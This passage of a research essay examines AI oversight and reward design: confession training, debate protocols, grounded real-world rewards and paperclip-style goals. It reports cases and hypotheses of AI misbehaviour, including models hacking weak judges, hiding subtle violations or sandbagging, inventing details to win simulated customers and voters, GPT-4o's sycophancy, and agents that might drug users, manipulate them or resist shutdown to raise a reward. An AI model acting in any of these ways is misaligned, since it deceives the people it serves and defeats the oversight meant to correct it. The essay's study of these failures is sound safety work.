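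In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but did not get the lengths right. One sentence labeled 12 has 20 words in the published English version. The model reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI expects honesty to be the easiest way to earn the confession reward, because a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that convinces the judge. Suppose a model has cheated, and the judge accepts a documented admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. Admitting earns 0.9 on average and denying earns 0.5. Training therefore favors admitting, even though half of false denials fool the judge, because the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

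This also explains why OpenAI can train confessions without knowing for certain which answers broke the rules. If it did know, it could penalize the violations directly.

### How often did the model confess?

OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking this way, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks meant to provoke hacking, scheming, hallucinations and failures to follow instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses, so the share of violations that went unreported must be higher. If half of the responses had broken an instruction, for example, that share would be 8.8%.

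According to OpenAI, almost all of the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. These misses belong in the table's cell for honest mistakes, so the 4.4% figure doesn't measure how often the model lied. The reward, however, penalizes a confused report in the same way as a deceptive one.

OpenAI also trained a model using a deliberately weak judge to score both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which the judge rated as more accurate while a stronger evaluator rated them as less accurate. Its confessions improved over the same period, until it admitted nearly every failure to comply. This is the best evidence for OpenAI's explanation, because the model had learned to fool the judge but still confessed to it honestly.

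OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used little computation and data. Confessions are still sometimes wrong, and they reveal bad behavior without preventing it.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. A related paper, *Split Personality Training* (2026), points out that confession training changes the same weights that produce the model's ordinary answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. The paper instead trains an honest persona into a small set of additional weights, which stay off while the main model works. It also describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests. This suggests that a model's willingness to admit things can extend beyond the cases covered in training.

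Without such training, self-reports can be very inaccurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave in described situations with how they actually behaved. The correlation was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behavior. Their answers about how AI assistants in general would behave had a correlation of 0.16 with their own behavior, so what little they could predict probably came from general knowledge about AI. Confessing is easier because the model reports on an answer it has just written and can reread.

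Models can also confess to faults they don't have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to traits nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations or promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. The researchers counted these admissions as false, though an ordinary model may well invent citations sometimes. OpenAI's reward should discourage false confessions, but only if the judge can recognize them.

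### Reducing a long argument to one check

Confessions rely on a model to point out its own faults, while debate relies on an opponent to do so. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue over a question in front of a human judge. The systems state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this zero-sum game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

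One of their examples is about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge doesn't want to test all sixteen numbers, so Alice has to split her claim in two, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is false.

| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
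| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 2 from 9 to 12, 1 from 13 to 16 | 9 to 12 |
| 2 primes from 9 to 12 | 1 from 9 to 10, 1 from 11 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
| 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks that each split adds up, sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and rules against Alice. Bob could have traced the extra prime to a single number wherever she had hidden it. If she had started with the right total, she could have split it correctly every time, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Each round halves the range, so a claim about the first billion numbers takes about 30 rounds and still ends with a single number to test.

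*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for software. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. Their dispute narrows to the behavior of a library that the function uses, and then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

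### What debate could reward in theory

Irving and colleagues compared kinds of supervision by replacing the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time. In the formulas, $q$ is the question, $\exists x$ means "there is a statement $x$ such that", and $\forall y$ means "for every reply $y$".

| What the judge does | Formula | Problems it covers |
|---|---|---|
| answers the question alone | $H(q)$ | P |
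| checks a proposed answer | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| checks an answer after one rebuttal | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| judges a debate with polynomially many turns | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

"AI safety via debate" places ordinary reinforcement learning in the second row of its table, because the model can find answers that the judge could not, but the judge must be able to recognize a good one. The last row is debate, which the paper proves can settle any problem in PSPACE with optimal play. This class contains every problem that a program can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long.

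If this worked in practice, it would considerably weaken the narrowing claim. What training could reward would depend on how well the debaters could find flaws and much less on what the judge could check alone. But Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real training to reach all of PSPACE. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six pixels identified 59.4% of the digits, and it identified 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

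The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. To win the prime game, Bob has to know the right count for every range, which could take far too long. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computation. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

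Their protocols also allow for disagreement among human raters. Suppose Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them see the flaw. This works if small errors in such estimates don't add up to a large error in the conclusion, and if people could have checked the whole argument given enough time.

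Without that restriction, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find. For example, Alice might claim that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that no range contains one. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Both debaters therefore know that she is wrong about at least one range, but Bob can't say which, so he loses under the old rules.

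In the 2025 protocol, Bob gives probabilities instead. He might say each of Alice's ten assertions has a 90% chance of being true. To earn points, Alice must pick an assertion whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She can't find the flaw either, so she will probably pick a true assertion, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. Bob can compete with Alice if he uses somewhat more computation than she does.

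An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is fragile, because Bob can assign low probabilities to many of her assertions. For the protocol to guarantee her a win, her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Even without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat an incorrect argument.

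Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclosed in a July 2026 revision of their paper that the main theorem in an earlier version had an error. The earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected version uses the separate probability of each assertion.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation made up of $s$ simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the debate. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits. Alice writes down the result of every operation, Bob uses 20 bits to name one that he disputes, and the judge reads 3 more bits for its result and two inputs.

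None of these theorems is about belief. A debater who makes an honest mistake loses in the same way as one who lies. Debate can make true statements easier to reward, but it still doesn't distinguish between the two columns of the table.

### Do real judges do better with a debate?

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct test of debate as a training method. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The model wrote solutions, and in the debate version it also played a critic that argued against them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six votes favored the solution, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the critique earned 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results,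 except in a comparison run.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| judge alone | 72.6% |
| judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. It was more useful later in training. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak. This matters most on tasks without an answer key, where developers can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at that point.

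The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. They think an unrestricted debater will probably learn to hack the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, on code and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

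People may gain more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about obscure scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. Across several experiments with 507 participants, they arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 49%, when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, a setup that resembles ordinary training on human feedback.

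Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. Human judges did best, at 65.3%, when several judges' weighted votes were combined. The change in people's minds is encouraging, but the figures are less encouraging as a training signal. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so a reward based on one person's verdict, at 57.6% accuracy, would be very noisy.

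Some of the errors may also be systematic. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They found that manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Training on such verdicts would keep rewarding those styles.

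### Honest only where someone might check?

A common objection to both methods is that they reward statements that hold up when checked, so a model could learn to be honest only where it expects a check. There is some evidence for this worry, since the late o3 checkpoint's honesty shifted with its beliefs about its grader.

For confessions, the problem is worst with subtle violations. Suppose a model secretly does worse than it could on a task, and the judge sees nothing wrong. The judge might accept 95% of denials but only 70% of admissions, because it sometimes can't follow the explanation. Training would then favor denial. A model could also earn full reward by confessing to a few small, obvious faults and omitting a serious one.

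Debate has a similar limit. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. A model's beliefs and its reasons for acting are often hidden in the same way. An opponent can show that a statement conflicts with the evidence, but usually can't show what the model believes. The judge also can't score whether the model would have been honest without a judge.

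One reply is that a model rarely knows exactly what its judge will notice. To conceal violations, it has to predict the judge correctly each time, which it can avoid by reporting everything. Developers can add to this uncertainty by giving the judge more time or information than the model expects. They can also build tasks with hidden opportunities to cheat, so that they know what an honest report should contain even when an ordinary judge would miss the cheating. Such tasks help only if honesty on them carries over to other tasks.

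Another reply is that pretraining text contains many examples of people reporting what they did, so a general habit of reporting may be easier to strengthen than a detailed policy of concealing whatever the judge would miss. The experiment with the weak judge supports this somewhat, because the model didn't carry its tricks over into its confessions. But the judge could easily confirm a miscounted sentence once the model had pointed it out, so the experiment provides little evidence about violations that are still hard to confirm after the model explains them.

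We think confession training probably teaches models to report blatant violations, but we are much less sure that it teaches honesty about things a judge couldn't confirm. Reports of blatant violations would already be valuable for many practical purposes, since a developer who learns that a model edited its tests can repair them.

The most practical reply is to keep checking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI system that works as a researcher from sabotaging its company's work. The developer would have to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the system will not become much less honest after release, and that its work can tolerate some errors. Training continues during deployment to keep the system honest, so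 a model that expected to be checked would be right. Continued checking could catch slow sabotage that needs many false results, but it offers little protection against a single lie that does its damage before anyone has checked it.

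## Rewards read from the world: sales, votes, heart rates and paperclips

Rubrics, confessions and debates all end in a judge's verdict, so the judge's mistakes become part of the reward. A checker can avoid this by reading a number that the world already produces, such as the sales in a shop's ledger or the heart rate on a fitness tracker, so that nobody has to judge whether the AI system's plan was good.

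The widening claim is most plausible for rewards of this kind, because counting works equally well for vaccine doses and paperclips. Bostrom remarked that simple goals would be easier to build than human-like values, and one of his examples was maximizing the number of paperclips in the reachable universe. He made the remark in passing and didn't separate scoring such a goal from getting a system to adopt it, although paperclips might be easier to score than human values without being easier to instill.

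### Rewards without a rater

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, propose training AI agents mainly on such readings. Usually, an expert rates an agent's answer before anyone has tried it. They object that the agent then can't get credit for a strategy that is better than the expert realizes. What they call a grounded reward measures consequences instead. For a cake recipe, it would come from someone who had eaten the cake rather than an expert who had only read the recipe.

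They list dozens of possible signals, including profit, exam results, likes, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1-Zero's training, but a program can check proofs written in a formal language.

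A single signal might even be enough to produce general ability. *Reward is enough* (2021), an earlier paper by Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, suggests that different rewards in different environments could produce abilities as distinct as a bat's echolocation and a chimpanzee's use of tools, because even a simple goal may require many skills in a complicated world. If this is right, a paperclip count could train a very capable agent, which would largely establish practical orthogonality for anything countable. This is still a hypothesis, and Silver and Sutton themselves say that earlier systems of this type mastered games and simulations but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world.

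They also acknowledge that an agent devoted to one number doesn't look like a useful assistant. Their proposed solution is to let the user's aims determine the reward:

1. The user states an aim, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a reward. For fitness, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase this reward.
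4. The user sometimes reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network to select or combine the signals better.

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization, with user feedback as the upper level and the measured signals as the lower one. A little human judgment can then guide a lot of learning. If a tracker takes a reading every minute and the user gives one rating a week, the agent gets 10,080 readings for each rating.

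Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to paperclips. If an agent's reward were a paperclip count, signs of human concern could change the reward before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. People similarly set targets for one another and revise them after someone games the system. Silver and Sutton add that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### A hundred bad options

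Steven Byrnes agrees in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but he thinks the plan for controlling it would fail. Byrnes, who studies how to give such agents safe motives, takes Silver and Sutton's examples and asks what would maximize each reward.

To increase the fitness reward, an agent could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker to register more steps. It could drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force them to exercise forever and stop them from switching the agent off. If the reward were exam results for a user who wants to learn Spanish over five years, the agent could bribe the examiner. It could also start by copying itself and acquiring as much money as possible, since money might help with the exam later.

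Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because a powerful enough agent could force or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. Even if the network can put different weights on a hundred signals, a clever method of choosing the weights won't help if every combination would lead to dangerous behavior when maximized. Byrnes calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit".

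Byrnes accepts that developers can currently correct the reward as they go, by switching off an agent that does something silly and changing its reward. He expects this to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. An agent whose goal is a high step count would then treat being switched off as an obstacle, and might hide what it was doing. Under the theorem on unmeasured attributes, repeatedly revising the reward can also work, but only if people can see what is going wrong and act quickly enough.

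One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that reward hacking also makes agents less useful, because an agent that writes convincing but worthless research papers isn't doing research. Companies might therefore have to solve reward hacking before they could build anything dangerously capable.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a person has a reward button and presses it only when they are sure that the agent has succeeded. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, they can wait until the money is in the bank and they have looked into how it got there. People can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The commenter objected that waiting for a person to grade the work would lose most of the value of automating it. Byrnes replied that the agent would still do the entire job and the person would check only the result.

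We think Byrnes has the stronger argument here. A slow check on the final result could train an agent to do profitable work without teaching it to care about the person holding the button. He thinks the arrangement would last until the agent could seize the button. He also says it wouldn't work for AI alignment research, because incorrect arguments in that field regularly convince people, so the person couldn't tell when to press it.

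Rewarding only short-term results would be safer. An agent trained to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to take over a country first. But Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue aims over months or years, so this restriction would rule out much of the benefit they hope for.

Byrnes acknowledges that his argument is weaker for language models. They learn in pretraining to produce what people would write, so he regards the apparent kindness of current models as some real evidence about them. An agent that learned nearly everything from rewards would not have learned to imitate people in this way. He also thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, though nobody knows what it is.

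### Simulated customers, voters and readers

Training is also limited when results are slow to arrive. If a change in fitness takes a month to show, a thousand users provide 12,000 results a year, whereas R1-Zero had about 5.3 million scored attempts. Silver and Sutton see the slowness of physical experience as a possible safety benefit, because it could limit how fast AI improves itself. However, a company that wanted faster results could use simulated people instead.

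In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete at writing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose a message. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, has the model imitate the message that the majority preferred and discards the other. A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

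The table shows how the models trained with text feedback did against their untrained versions, where 50% would be a tie. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems.

| Task and model | Share of choices won | False or misleading content, before and after | Other problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | not measured |
| sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% | not measured |
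| elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | populism: 26.7%, 29.9% |
| elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% | populism: 23.0%, 25.0% |
| social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | encouraging harm: 1.6%, 1.9% |
| social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% | encouraging harm: 1.0%, 1.4% |

The problems grew in nine of the ten comparisons. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it reported 80 deaths instead of the 78 in the article.

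The filter explains why training allowed this. The simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the product description, so an invented detail earned as many votes as an equally attractive true one. Inventing details also has an advantage, because a writer who can make things up has more attractive details to choose from. A real shop would eventually learn about some of the false claims through returns and bad reviews, but the simulation ended when the customer chose.

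The size of the effect is less clear than the abstract of El and Zou's paper suggests. The abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models. A Llama model made the 4.9% gain, while the Qwen model that produced the extra disinformation gained only 2.4 points. The 14% rise in deceptive sales pitches was from 2.28% to 2.60%. If the researchers tested one pitch per product, that is about three extra pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to about 49 on the same assumption, is much more convincing.

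Deception and success also did not always increase together. Qwen made more misleading sales pitches even though it barely won more customers, while Llama's social media posts won more readers and became more accurate. Training on popularity could therefore make a model more or less truthful, though truthfulness mostly got worse.

The simulated audience is another weakness. El and Zou cite work showing that language models can misrepresent human behavior or exaggerate their own biases when they simulate people. They tested one result on real participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But they didn't run this test for elections or social media, and the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy.

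### When users did the scoring

OpenAI has had a similar problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

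ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added these ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

For example, suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9.

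| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| one fifth | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| one half | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Training starts to favor flattery once the ratings make up more than a third of the total. Neither signal has changed by then, and each may still be useful on its own.

Users rate an answer soon after they read it, while the results of quitting a job on the model's advice take months to appear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what people want, but it takes longer to measure, and many other events will affect it in the meantime.

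The episode partly supports Silver and Sutton, because people noticed a bad reward and the company changed course within days. But their plan relies on user feedback to correct the other signals, and in this case that feedback was the faulty signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead with the update because users liked it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users. An automatic system that relied only on those users' feedback would also have approved the update.

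### Four goals and their readings

Companies already want to improve sales and user ratings. The table compares sales with a stranger goal, a medical goal, and a goal that nobody knows how to measure well.

| Goal | What a checker could read | Cost and delay | A different outcome with the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| more paperclips | a sensor that counts objects leaving a machine | almost nothing, at once | the same clips pass the sensor twice |
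| a lower resting heart rate | a fitness tracker | one device per person; a reading every night, but weeks or months for fitness to change | the user takes a drug that slows the heart |
| higher sales | the shop's ledger | almost nothing, since the shop keeps one anyway; days, or weeks if returns count | customers buy because of a false claim |
| a person's flourishing | surveys, long interviews, health records, the views of friends | hours of skilled work per person, over years | someone with low expectations reports being content |

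Paperclips are by far the easiest to score. But the reward depends on the count, not the clips themselves, so this goal must pass the same filter as the others. Suppose an agent runs a small factory four times, and its reward is the number on the sensor.

| What the agent did | Clips made | Sensor count | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| made sound clips | 1,000 | 1,000 | −0.08 |
| made clips too weak to hold paper | 1,000 | 1,000 | −0.08 |
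| made sound clips and ran them past the sensor three times | 500 | 1,500 | 1.49 |
| made sound clips slowly | 600 | 600 | −1.33 |

The usable paperclips and the useless ones get the same advantage, and training reinforces only the attempt that made the fewest clips. Someone who wanted a paperclip maximizer would therefore not get one. For the same reason, someone who wanted an honest salesman might not get one either.

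The goals differ more in how easily someone could close these gaps. The factory owner could add a device that clips each product to a sheet of paper and drops it into a sealed box, which would cost a little more and take another second. A doctor could test for drugs and measure how far the user can run. A shop could wait two months and subtract returns, though this delays the reward and still misses customers who never learn they were misled. Each added measure of flourishing is expensive, and people disagree about which measures to include.

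### What counts as a paperclip?

The owner's list of repairs is short only because the factory is small. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) points out that the instruction to maximize paperclips leaves a lot unspecified, such as whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a computer simulation. Showing the machine a sample clip and asking for more things like it doesn't help much, because someone still has to specify how they should be alike. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, then a machine that turns all the paper and all the people into clips has failed.

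Petersen makes an optimistic argument from this: no one could program all these details in advance, so a superintelligent machine would have to learn them by looking for the interpretation that fits best with its other beliefs and aims. It would see its project as a continuation of its designers', ask why they wanted paperclips, and decide to make useful ones. The same reasoning would lead it to take other people's goals into account, and Petersen thinks that reasoning about everyone's goals in this way may simply be ethics. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical.

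Petersen's point about missing detail is a good one, but outcome training fills in the details without any such reflection. If the sensor is a beam of light across a conveyor belt, staples count, because anything that interrupts the beam counts. This settles whether any given object counts, even though nobody made those choices. Petersen's machine starts out uncertain about its goal and wants to get it right, but a training score doesn't give a machine that desire.

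Petersen discusses a machine that gets its reward when a camera sees a large pile of paperclips. Such a machine may learn to look at photographs of paperclips instead. Fooling several different sensors at once would be harder, and he suggests that evolution did something similar by giving people separate rewards for eating, mating and so on. He also concedes that someone might specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and that a machine with this simple goal would still be very dangerous.

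The missing detail therefore limits Bostrom's remark but doesn't refute it. It may be easy to get a machine to pursue a simple goal if any simple goal will do, but getting it to pursue paperclips in the sense an office worker would recognize takes more work, because the trainer has to rule out the photographs, the recounted clips and the microscopic ones. That task resembles the ordinary problem of getting an AI to do what people mean.

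### Easier to score, easier to learn?

A goal is easy to score when a short rule and an available record are enough to determine the result. Winning at chess meets this test, but so do some goals no human would hold. Others, such as counting the sand on Boracay, are hard to check, so non-human goals are not easier to score as a group. Much of what people care about also fails the test, especially flourishing. A version of Bostrom's remark is therefore still true: many simple goals that no human would hold are easier to score than human values taken together. They are not easier to score than sales or exam results, which explains why the proposals and experiments so far have mostly used measures that somebody already wanted to raise.

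A score that is easy to obtain doesn't show that such goals are also easier to learn. Byrnes illustrates the gap between a reward and a goal with the many people who avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking the drugs would be rewarding. An agent rewarded for a paperclip count might similarly end up wanting clips, a high count, or something else that helped it earn reward during training. El and Zou measured what their models wrote on the training tasks, so their results show a change in behavior but can't show that any model came to want sales.

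A language model's prior probably makes the stranger goals less likely. Its training text describes many people who want to help a friend or close a sale, and hardly anyone who wants paperclips for their own sake. El and Zou's models became more popular by exaggerating in familiar human ways, and GPT-4o became more popular by flattering people. We expect a model rewarded for the number of paperclips it makes to become a good factory manager long before it values paperclips for their own sake.

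That expectation depends on the human text, and an agent of the kind Silver and Sutton describe, which learned almost everything from readings from the world, would have much less of it to draw on. For such an agent, faster scoring could matter a great deal, because a sensor that counts paperclips can supply thousands of rewards in the time it takes to interview one person about their life. We think the claim that non-human goals are easier to learn is most likely to be true of these agents, but the evidence from today's language models can't confirm it.
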